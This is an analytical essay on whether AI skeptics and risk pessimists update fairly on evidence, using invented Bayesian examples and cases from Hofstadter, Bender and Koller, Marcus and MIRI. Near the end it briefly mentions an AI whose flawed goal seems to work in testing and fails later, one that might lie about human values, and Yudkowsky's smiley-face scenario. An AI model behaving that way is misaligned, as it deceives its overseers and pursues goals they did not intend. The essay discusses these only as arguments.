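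The psychologist Gershman concludes that people who keep a belief after contrary evidence may be updating correctly if they have a strong prior and a plausible auxiliary assumption to blame, although we tend to assume they are biased. He doesn't claim that people really are this rational, and he thinks the same kind of reasoning can help keep conspiracy theories alive.

### The objection that anyone can choose the numbers

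The main objection to this approach is that people can choose whatever priors they want. Mayo calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem", in which the student already knows the answer and has to find probabilities that produce it. An astronomer who gave the assumption about the tides the advantages that Dorling gave Newton's theory would have blamed Newton's theory by the same arithmetic. Mayo thinks the calculation can describe how somebody divided the blame but can't show that they divided it correctly.

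She also points to the chance of seeing the result if the theory is false, which you can only work out by averaging over every possible rival, including theories nobody has thought of yet. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom she quotes, thought this would require predicting the future history of science. A skeptic similarly struggles to say how often AI systems would pass some test if they could reason generally, since nobody knows what all such systems would be like.

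Mayo's own answer is to investigate the auxiliary assumption directly. During the 1919 eclipse, astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight, and one set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, blamed a distorted mirror. His belief only made Newton's supporters more suspicious of him. The evidence that counted was a data analysis showing that the mirror was at fault, which people could check whatever they thought of Einstein.

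She adds that doubting an assumption doesn't show that it's false. On her account, the moon's motion gave astronomers a reason not to blame Newton's theory yet, but by itself it didn't justify near certainty that the tides were responsible. Similarly, a skeptic who can't rule out a flaw in a test hasn't shown that the test is flawed.

Mayo is right that no calculation can replace an inspection of the test, but the choice of priors and likelihoods is more constrained than it looks. Gershman answers a similar charge against Bayesian models of the mind by pointing out that once you have measured someone's priors and likelihoods independently, Bayes's rule allows only one posterior. A skeptic who writes these numbers down before a test can't quietly change them afterwards. Even without a written record, numbers that make a failed prediction lower a belief only slightly also make a successful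 one raise it less.

### When a machine passes a skeptic's test

The numbers in this example are invented. A skeptic believes H, "these systems cannot reason generally", with probability 0.80, and A, "only a general reasoner passes this test", with probability 0.70, and treats the two as independent. If both are true, the skeptic puts the chance of a pass at 0.02, to allow for luck or a marking error. If H is true and A is false, the test has some shortcut that lets a system pass without general reasoning, and the chance is 0.4. If H is false, the chance is 0.6, because even a system that can reason generally may fail.

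| Combination | Prior | Chance of a pass | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.0112 |
| H true, A false | 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.0960 |
| H false | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.1200 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.2272 |

The system passes. H is true in the first two rows, so its new probability is (0.0112 + 0.0960)/0.2272, or about 0.47. A is true in the first row and in 70% of the third (0.1200 × 0.70 = 0.0840), so its new probability is (0.0112 + 0.0840)/0.2272, or about 0.42.

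If the system had failed, the three products would have been 0.56 × 0.98 = 0.5488, 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.1440 and 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.0800. Their sum is 0.7728, so H would have risen to 0.6928/0.7728, or about 0.90.

The skeptic can blame the test, because after the pass A is more likely false than true. But the skeptic began by thinking H four times as likely to be true as false, and now has to think it slightly more likely false than true. By the skeptic's own numbers, there is a 0.42 chance that H is true and the test was flawed, a 0.05 chance that H is true and the pass was a fluke on a sound test, and a 0.53 chance that H is false.

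Suppose the skeptic now inspects the test, as Mayo recommends. If the test is sound, H falls to 0.12. If the skeptic proves that the test has a shortcut, only the combinations in which A is false remain, and H recovers to 0.096/(0.096 + 0.036), or 0.73. This is still below 0.80 because the example assumes that a general reasoner is somewhat more likely than other systems to pass even a flawed test.

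The skeptic could object that a flawed test has no bearing on reasoning, and put the chance of a pass at 0.6 whether or not H is true. Proving the flaw would then return the skeptic's probability for H to 0.80. But a failure on the flawed test would not have changed that probability either.

A more confident skeptic, who starts with H at 0.95 and keeps all the other numbers, ends at 0.81 after the pass. This is the same adjustment as going from 0.80 to 0.47. A pass is about 4.5 times as likely if H is false as if it is true, so each skeptic divides the odds on H by 4.5. The confident skeptic's concession looks much smaller, but their doubt has nearly quadrupled, from 0.05 to 0.19. Dorling prefers odds because, he warns, the usual scale from 0 to 1 makes falls from near-certainty look smaller than they are.

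Two people can disagree about H before and after a test and still agree on how much the result should count. They are more likely to make progress by arguing about whether 4.5 is the right figure than by accusing each other of stubbornness.

### When a pessimist has a quiet year

The pessimist's numbers are also invented. Here H is "AI systems of the kind now being built are prone to cause serious harm", and the pessimist gives it a probability of 0.50. Even if H is true, serious harm in any one year is unlikely, so a benign year has probability 0.90. If H is false, a benign year has probability 0.95 rather than 1, because someone might still misuse a system or deploy it carelessly.

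The year is benign, so the two products are 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.450 and 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the probability of H falls from 0.50 to 0.450/0.925, or about 0.49. After a harmful incident, the products would have been 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.050 and 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the probability of H would have risen to 0.050/0.075, or about 0.67.

The pessimist's confidence in H falls by about one percentage point after a benign year but would have risen by about seventeen after an incident. This can look rigged to a critic, but the expected change before the year begins is zero. Both the pessimist and a critic who thinks H is false expected a benign year, so it does little to decide between them. An incident is twice as likely if H is true as if it is false, so it is much better evidence. The pessimist gives a benign year a probability of 0.925 and an incident 0.075, so the fall is about twelve times as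 likely as the rise and about one-twelfth as large.

Someone who forecasts safe outcomes and accepts the same numbers should become about one point more confident that H is false after a quiet year, and about seventeen points less confident after an incident. If they treat every quiet year as a major vindication, they greatly overstate the evidence.

The pessimist could make a benign year count less against H by claiming that such a year has probability 0.94 if H is true. A benign year would then lower the probability of H only to 0.497. But an incident would raise it only to 0.55, so the pessimist couldn't treat an incident as strong confirmation of H.

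### Why both results cannot count in favour

The two cases follow the same rule, which is that the expected posterior equals the prior. In other words, if you take the probability you would hold after each possible result and weight it by how likely that result is, the average has to be the probability you hold now. For a test that can only be passed or failed:

P(pass) × P(H given a pass) + P(fail) × P(H given a failure) = P(H)

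The first product is the probability that H is true and the system passes, and the second is the probability that H is true and the system fails. The system must either pass or fail, so the two products add up to the probability of H. In the skeptic's case, 0.2272 × 0.47 is about 0.107 and 0.7728 × 0.90 is about 0.693, which add up to 0.80.

Your present confidence in H should be the average of the confidence you would have after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely you think each result is. If both results would raise your confidence, it is too low now, and you should raise it without waiting for the test. Some pessimists hold theories on which good behaviour by an AI is a warning. The rule allows this only if they also find bad behaviour at least slightly reassuring.

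Dorling discusses an apparent exception, in which a theory's prediction fails but the result still supports the theory. Suppose an enthusiast predicts that AI will score 90% on a benchmark by December, a skeptic predicts 20%, and the score turns out to be 80%. The enthusiast's prediction has failed, but most people would rightly think better of the enthusiast's view than before. This doesn't break the rule, because other results, such as a score of 15%, would have counted against that view.

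The rule gives a simple way to check whether someone is treating evidence fairly, which we can call the symmetry test. If they counted failure on a test as evidence for their claim, they must count success on it as evidence against the claim. Chollet, for example, would have had to count a high ARC score from a larger model without added reasoning as evidence against his doubts about scale. Likewise, an enthusiast who would have called a high score a sign that AGI was near must count a low score as a sign that it is further away.

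A skeptic's confidence can change by different amounts after a pass and after a failure, but the drop after a pass, multiplied by the chance of a pass, has to equal the rise after a failure, multiplied by the chance of a failure. Suppose a skeptic gives a system a 10% chance of passing, it fails, and the skeptic becomes two percentage points more confident. A pass would then have had to lower the skeptic's confidence by 0.02 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.18, or eighteen points. For the same rise after a failure, the more certain the skeptic was that the system would fail, the larger the drop after a pass has to be.

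This partly answers Mayo's objection, because the symmetry test requires only that the skeptic use the same priors for both results, not that anyone agree with them. Someone who starts from strange priors and updates consistently will pass, so the test can catch an unfair change of standard but can't show that the original belief was reasonable.

The symmetry test also doesn't apply to people who never counted the failures. If a skeptic said all along that a benchmark was worthless, and didn't cite the machines' low scores on it, a high score doesn't count against their view. The test does apply to someone who dismisses benchmarks only after a pass. Gershman describes how people can protect a belief by attacking a whole source of evidence, such as the news media, instead of disputing each report. By the symmetry test, someone who does this must also stop using favourable reports from that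 source.

Learning something new about the test can also change how much weight a result deserves. If someone learns between a failure and a pass that the questions had leaked into the training data, they can reasonably give the pass less weight than they had planned, as long as they say so.

### Ten quiet years

A single benign year lowers the pessimist's odds on H so little that ignoring it seems harmless, but the effect compounds. Each benign year multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the years are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by 0.947^10, or about 0.58. A pessimist who started at even odds is then at 0.58 to 1, a probability of about 0.37.

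Someone who rounds each year's change down to nothing will still be at 0.50 after ten years. They can defend each of the ten decisions, since no single year's change was worth arguing about, but they end up thirteen points higher than their own numbers imply. They also never face a moment when everybody is watching to see whether they concede, as a skeptic does when a machine passes their test.

The assumption that the years are independent is doubtful, though. Perhaps AI can only do serious harm once it can act on its own for weeks at a time. If it couldn't do that in any of the ten years, that one limitation would have produced all ten benign results whether or not H was true. In the extreme case, ten such years count as no more evidence than one, and H should still be at about 0.49. For the same reason, Goldman's followers add nothing to the evidence.

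The yearly ratio may also change. If H is true, the danger should grow as systems become more capable and people give them more control. In some later year, a benign outcome might have a probability of 0.80 if H is true and still 0.95 if it is false. That year would count for about as much as three earlier ones. So a pessimist who says the early years don't count because the systems were too weak has to expect later years to count for more, and should ideally say in advance which ability will make the systems dangerous.

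The same argument about weak systems also applies to people who forecast safe outcomes. If the AI of the past ten years couldn't have done much harm, they can't count those years as ten separate pieces of evidence that more capable AI will be safe.

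## How capability skeptics have revised what would impress them

Hardly any capability skeptics have written down probabilities like those in the invented examples. But several have published a claim that no machine could do a certain thing, or that only an intelligent machine could, and later published a reaction to a machine that did it. A reader who compares the two dated texts can see what the skeptic changed and whether they also revised any belief to account for the change.

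### The AI effect

The AI effect is usually summarized as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, printed the line in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and credited it to Larry Tesler, the computer scientist behind cut, copy and paste. Tesler later said that he had been misquoted, and that his version was that *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet. He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

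Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the AI history *Machines Who Think*, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the AI programs that work, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that people tend to call a system "just computation" once they understand it.

Much apparent goalpost shifting is only a change of label. A bank isn't evading anything when it describes its software for reading handwritten checks as character recognition. The goalposts can have shifted only if someone said beforehand that reading handwriting takes intelligence. That person may now be downgrading the task because a machine can do it, to protect human uniqueness. Or they may have thought the task needed broad intelligence and learned otherwise when a narrow machine did it.

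Skeptics who say that a machine's success at a task wasn't real intelligence after all may have learned something about the task, or they may only be protecting human uniqueness. Those who have learned something can point to how the machine did it. They won't automatically downgrade the next task if a machine does that one by more general means, and they will stop citing machines' old failures at the first task as a sign of stupidity. Those who are only protecting human uniqueness have no reason to do either.

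The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for the protective reaction in ordinary people, in five studies with 5,111 participants published in 2023. They first sorted human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those people think are distinctively human, such as humor, personality and beliefs. In one study, about 800 people read an article about either AI advances or trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. A later study found the same effect when the researchers merely mentioned AI advances.

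In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that participants did not rate the shared attributes as any less essential. This differs somewhat from Tesler's account, which implies that logic and language should have become less essential once machines had them. The participants instead attached more importance to other attributes.

The experiments also can't show that any particular skeptic moved the goalposts. The participants were lay people who hadn't made predictions. They rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can think humor is essential to being human and still accept that a humorless machine is intelligent. Santoro and Monin ran the studies in the months before ChatGPT became popular, and they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely would still react this way.

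### Hofstadter on chess

The book that made Tesler's remark famous also contains one of the clearest failed predictions about AI. Near the end, Hofstadter listed ten "Questions and Speculations", one of which asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no, reasoning that any program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He called these answers personal opinions that might change.

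In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted New York Times report, quotes Douglas Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that you can bypass deep thinking in chess just as you can fly without flapping your wings. Hofstadter had therefore given up chess as a test of thought more than a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov over a whole match, in May 1997.

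Hofstadter held a standard and dropped it as a machine was about to meet it. Whether he shifted the goalposts depends on which belief he should have become less confident in. Deep Blue refuted his auxiliary assumption that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and he gave that up in public. He had not said in 1979 that machines couldn't think.

He also had good independent reasons to blame the test, because anyone could find out how limited Deep Blue's knowledge was. Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, that the program couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or even what checkmate is. This is like the case in which the invented skeptic proves that a test has a shortcut, and recovers most of the lost confidence.

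In 1996 Hofstadter fell back on an older standard of his, which weakens the objection a critic could raise that he simply moved on to the next thing machines couldn't do. He said that chess was less lofty than music and writing, which "require a soul". Music was already on his 1979 list, where he wrote that a program would one day compose beautiful music, but not soon, because it would first need emotions as complex as ours. He also said that he would be troubled if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level.

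The composer David Cope wrote a program that imitated the styles of dead composers, and some musically trained listeners took one of its pieces for real Chopin. Douglas Hofstadter lectured on the program for years. He thought he might have to conclude that Chopin, music, or the human mind was shallower than he had believed. He accepted that one of his own beliefs would have to change, rather than protecting human uniqueness by saying the pieces weren't really music.

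He was less willing to change his mind on the larger question. In a January 2007 interview he said he wouldn't have predicted that the champion would lose to "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture", or that a car would drive itself across the Nevada desert as early as it did. He allowed that there might be some truth in the idea that growing computing power would produce things that have something in common with our minds, but he still thought the car was closer to a thermostat than to a human mind. Two surprises in the same direction had changed his view slightly, which may have been about right if both systems were as narrow as he thought.

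Davis, who agreed with Hofstadter, did worse on the symmetry test because he treated a human win as proof of the theory but would not count a defeat against it. He called the chess prediction "thoroughly disproved", but said the 1996 match had proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Davis argued that Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and seeing where the machine was weak, which is the kind of abstraction Hofstadter's book is about. Kasparov lost the next year, but Davis had already said that the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame this ability within chess.

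Deep Blue also posed difficulties for enthusiasts such as Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He expected the computer to win as people do, by knowing where to look, and by 1996 he admitted that he hadn't foreseen how much brute calculation would contribute. He still described Deep Blue as thinking, because its search was also somewhat selective. He counted the machine as a success for his theory, even though it reached the goal largely by a method that his theory didn't lead him to expect.

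Other skeptics barely changed their positions, or changed them readily. The philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue's win to a pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic. His standard had not shifted. He had already argued in 1980 that a machine could give all the right answers and understand nothing, and he asked for consciousness, which no chess result could show. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalled telling his AI students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, and wrote that he and many others had "been proved wrong". He also compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same image to argue the opposite. Their disagreement was about the word "think", so the match could hardly settle it.

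### Hofstadter on language models

In 2022 Hofstadter wrote in The Economist that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. He called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it was unaware it had no idea.

A year later, in a podcast interview, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he found this traumatic. He had always thought computers could rival human intelligence in principle, but so far in the future that it didn't worry him. Now he feared they would soon eclipse people. He had suggested that chess turned out to need less thought than he had supposed, but he didn't say the same about conversation, and he offered no replacement test.

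The different reactions to Deep Blue and the language models of 2023 were justified. Deep Blue only played chess, and its method clearly wouldn't carry over to other tasks. The language models could discuss poetry and make some attempt at chess, which is closer to the bored program Hofstadter had imagined in 1979. Someone who only wanted to protect human uniqueness would have reacted to both in the same way.

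Openly changing one's mind doesn't make the new belief correct. Hofstadter based his earlier estimate largely on his sense of how deep human thought is, and his later one largely on how fluent the models had become. In July 2023 he also complained in The Atlantic that a passage GPT-4 had written in imitation of him was hollow. He had come to fear the models but did not admire their prose, and neither reaction is strong evidence of how close they were to human intelligence.

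### The Turing test

Critics often cite the Turing test as a goalpost that skeptics moved. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague. In his original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

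The psychologist Cameron Jones and the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen ran several versions of the Turing test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to one party for five minutes. The judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and took real people for people 67% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported two experiments that returned to Turing's three-way arrangement, in which each judge talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then had to say which was the person. The judges were undergraduates in one experiment and people recruited online in the other.

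A judge who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the machine half the time. The results were:

| System | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without those instructions | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the people it was competing with. Without one, they picked it only about 36% of the time, so its success depended largely on the persona.

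Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* treats the muted response to this result as another case of raising the bar. Accusing a particular person of this requires evidence that they accepted the test and then rejected it because a machine passed.

Most of the standard objections to the Turing test are much older than the result. Users of ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, grew attached to it even though they knew it was a program, so researchers knew early on that people are quick to see a mind behind words. Searle's Chinese room argument dates from 1980. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an unintelligent machine that would pass the test by looking up a stored reply to everything a judge might type. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford called the test harmful in 1995 because they thought imitating people was the wrong goal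 for the field. In 2014, after a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of its judges, Marcus argued that the test rewarded evasion and suggested asking a program to watch a television show and answer questions about it.

None of these people could have invented their objection to dismiss GPT-4.5's 2025 result. Some newer complaints concern this particular study, in which the conversations were short, the judges had no special training, and the machine needed instructions on how to seem human. These complaints are reasonable, and researchers could address them by running longer games with expert judges. Skeptics who make them should be willing to specify how long the games should be and how much expertise the judges should have.

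By the symmetry test, people who used to cite chatbots' failures in the Turing test as evidence that machines weren't intelligent do owe a concession. Five minutes of convincing small talk turned out to require less than many had assumed, which fits the learning interpretation of the AI effect better than the protective one. Even ELIZA, a very crude program, managed it 23% of the time.

### Bender and Koller's arithmetic

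In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Bender and Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot in principle learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and a language model as any system trained only to predict text.

Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes his place. They accept that the octopus might keep up the small talk for a long time. But when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus fails because it doesn't know what any of the words refer to.

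Bender and Koller's argument is hard to test because it is made in principle, but their appendix contains a testable claim. They prompted GPT-2 five times with "Three plus five equals". Four continuations gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, which was trained on the same task as GPT-2 but had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). When the prompt included some worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers looked for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in the training text and found 17, so the model hadn't simply memorized them. Its mistakes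 often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. It did badly on five-digit sums but could easily add three and five.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bender and Koller allowed that special codes in a prompt might give a model information beyond pure form, and a defender of their claim could say the same of worked examples. But GPT-3 also got about 77% of the two-digit additions right without any examples, so the claim about "any pure LM" was wrong.

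The thesis about meaning could still be right. A defender can say that adding numbers correctly doesn't require understanding them, much as Hofstadter decided that chess didn't require thought. But by the symmetry test, if correct answers don't show understanding, GPT-2's wrong answers didn't show a lack of it, so the appendix no longer supports the thesis.

The paper shows the same problem arising before any result was in. Some models learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. In the next sentence they said a "perhaps surprising consequence" would then be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They deserve some credit for naming a result that might count against them. But they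 had also decided how to explain it without giving up their conclusion, so it could change only their view of translation.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" Turing test, but they also said that small talk might not expose it. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats therefore didn't meet their standard. However, they never said how sensitive the test had to be, so a defender of their prediction could reject any test that a machine passes.

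Bender still holds the thesis she and Koller argued for in 2020, that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. She restated it in 2023 with a new thought experiment, which asks whether someone alone in the National Library of Thailand, with nothing but Thai text, would ever learn Thai. The thesis covers less of the field than it did, because developers now also train chatbots on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller said that extra information of this kind could let a system learn some meaning, so the claim that today's chatbots understand nothing needs a further argument.

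### Marcus's lists of errors

Marcus has usually argued by collecting models' mistakes. In a January 2020 essay, he gave GPT-2 a series of everyday situations to complete. When six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. He described GPT-2 as a "monumental experiment" testing John Locke's idea that the mind starts blank and learns everything from experience, and wrote that the experiment had so far failed. He took this as a sign that it was time to invest in other approaches.

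Later models stopped making many of these mistakes. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said in 2022 that updates had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. In his post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander reports that GPT-3 got 63% of Marcus's questions right, while a five-year-old he tested got 73%. One child is a small sample, but GPT-3 was no longer failing as broadly as GPT-2 had. GPT-3 can't have learned from the mistakes Marcus published in 2020, because its training text came from 2019 or earlier.

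Marcus replied that Alexander was "quite right" that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly. But he saw "no reason whatsoever" to think anyone had fixed the underlying problem, which was that the systems lacked cognitive models of the world. He argued that more data had made them better at matching patterns, but that he and Davis could still easily break them. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day.

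Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to find failures too, so the result couldn't have settled their disagreement. The bet also wouldn't have measured how often the model failed. If two examiners asked 300 questions in a day, a model that got 20% wrong would give them about 60 failures to publish, and a model that got 2% wrong would still give them about six. Six vivid mistakes make nearly as good an article as 60, though the second model errs a tenth as often. To show that a class of error persists, a skeptic would have to describe the class in advance, write new questions of that kind for each new model, and report the error rate next to the rate for people.

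Marcus also fails the symmetry test here. He treated GPT-2's failures as evidence that learning from data alone doesn't work, so he should have treated GPT-3's better answers as some evidence that it does. He could fairly argue that this evidence was weak, since a system without a model of the world might still answer many questions by matching patterns, but even weak evidence should change his view a little.

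Suppose, using invented numbers, that Marcus gave a probability of 0.20 to a system having a model of the world. A system with such a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.95, and one without it gets the answer by pattern matching with probability 0.60. A correct answer raises his 0.20 to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.48), or about 0.28. A wrong one lowers it to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.32), or about 0.03. With these numbers, a failure changes his estimate more than a success does, as he would want. But "no reason whatsoever" would be right only if pattern matching got the answer as often as a real model of the world does, and then failures wouldn't change his estimate either.

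His central complaint still applied to several later models. In August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5, Marcus wrote that the problems he had pointed out for a quarter of a century "still lingered", giving as one example the model's struggle to follow the rules of chess. This failure is better evidence about understanding than Deep Blue's victory was, because a language model has read the rules many times and a system that understood them wouldn't make illegal moves. In a lecture that October he called language models "deeply flawed imitators", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that by December he was describing them as useful, and as groundwork for a different kind of AI that might deliver what they hadn't.

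### Marcus on GPT-6 Astra

*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) appeared on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released the model. Marcus called the model impressive and, judging by the reports available then, a genuine advance. He wrote that he had campaigned for nearly a decade for symbolic world models, in which a system represents its surroundings with explicit symbols and rules, and that seeing an OpenAI product create and use them was "extraordinarily" vindicating. He also wrote that the model's ARC-AGI result was not proof of AGI, that he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and that his whole response was very tentative.

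This was a concession, since Marcus had said in 2022 that the lack of such models was the underlying problem. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Marcus asked how robust this ability is, which researchers can test. He didn't deny the ability or call it a trick, as someone protecting human uniqueness probably would have.

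His claim to vindication is harder to judge, because he had made two predictions. He predicted that AI would need symbolic models of the world, and Astra's success supports this. He also predicted that systems which learn mainly from data wouldn't acquire such models, and whether he was right depends on how Astra got them. If OpenAI's engineers built symbolic machinery into it, both predictions held up. If the ability emerged from training, only the first did, and the experiment that Marcus declared a failure in 2020 had partly succeeded.

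In 2022, Alexander gave a 66% chance that the first AGI would grow out of deep learning without people deliberately adding the kind of symbolic system Marcus recommends. A shorthand the model devised for itself looks more like Alexander's route, but we can't tell from a model's notes how its makers built it. Marcus said in his post that outsiders know little about how Astra works. Until they know more, he should claim credit for the first prediction and leave the second open.

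On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and Marcus objected that he had given neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus produced a ten-point definition of AGI and thought Astra met one or two of the points. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) adds his broader point that good benchmark results don't show that a system can handle the full range of things people do.

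*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped write a published definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, some of which look more like superintelligence. But Marcus agreed to those tasks at the end of 2024, long before Astra, so he didn't write a harder list in response to it. He could still be at fault for holding two standards and switching to the harder one when a system came close to meeting the easier one. To support that charge, Forrester would have to show that Astra meets the definition Marcus helped write, not just that the ten tasks are harder.

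Marcus would be easier to judge if he committed to one definition. On 3 September he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the bet's ten tasks. If the ten-point definition he gave a few days later is the same list, he had already conceded one or two of them.

R&D World reported in the spring that Huang had told an interviewer that AGI had already been achieved. He defined it then as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon fades away, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. If AGI already existed in the spring, it can't have arrived in September unless he had since adopted a stricter definition, and he didn't give one.

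## How risk pessimists have reinterpreted benign outcomes

Risk pessimists, more often than skeptics, have to explain why a harm didn't happen or why a machine behaved better than they had led people to expect. The longest dispute of this kind is about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and whose leaders think advanced AI is very likely to kill everyone.

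### Did GPT-4 solve a problem that MIRI had called hard?

After GPT-4 came out in 2023, critics said that Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that it would be hard to get a machine to understand human values, and that GPT-4 plainly understood them. MIRI's staff replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand people, and that the hard part was making it care.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, accepts that reply but thinks it misses a better objection. He says MIRI also worried about a problem between knowing human values and caring about them, which it called value identification or value specification. The problem is to produce an explicit function that rates any outcome roughly as a person would, so that programmers could give it to a machine as its goal. A system that merely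 understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie about them or say nothing.

GPT-4 can judge whether an outcome is good, and Barnett considers its judgments nearly as reliable as an average person's. It also tends to do what people mean rather than what they literally say. Barnett argues that MIRI expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them. He concludes that specifying them has turned out easier than expected, so MIRI should consider the whole problem somewhat easier than it did.

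The older texts partly support each side. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a man in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. He has a device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about any outcome he can specify, but he can't specify it in English. He asks for the greatest possible distance between his mother and the center of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. When he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares all the values that led you to make it.

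In May 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that its example contains no AI, and said the essay is about how much information human values contain, which matters for what a superintelligence would have to want. He is right that the essay doesn't show a machine misunderstanding anyone, since the Outcome Pump, the device in the example, doesn't understand anything. But Barnett opens his post by asking readers not to attribute that view to MIRI. He takes the essay to be about how hard it is to say everything you want, which it clearly is.

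Yudkowsky's 2008 writings are closer to the modern dispute because they discuss machines that learn. In a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he criticized the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training a machine to recognize happiness in human faces and voices and then making that happiness the goal of a more powerful machine. Yudkowsky warned that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would hardly make a mistake that any person could avoid. In the essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty was conveying a category such as "good", whose boundaries no set of labeled examples could settle.

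MIRI's defenders can fairly say that the smiley-face problem concerns what the machine pursues, regardless of what it knows. The 2008 chapter also warns that a flawed goal may seem to work during testing and fail only when circumstances change, so a well-behaved GPT-4 doesn't contradict it. But Yudkowsky also described the problem as one of conveying a category, and he thought labeled examples would not be enough. GPT-4 learned from human writing and from people's ratings of its answers, and it will say no if asked whether a galaxy of molecular smiley faces would be good. On that point, Hibbard's position looks stronger than it did in 2008.

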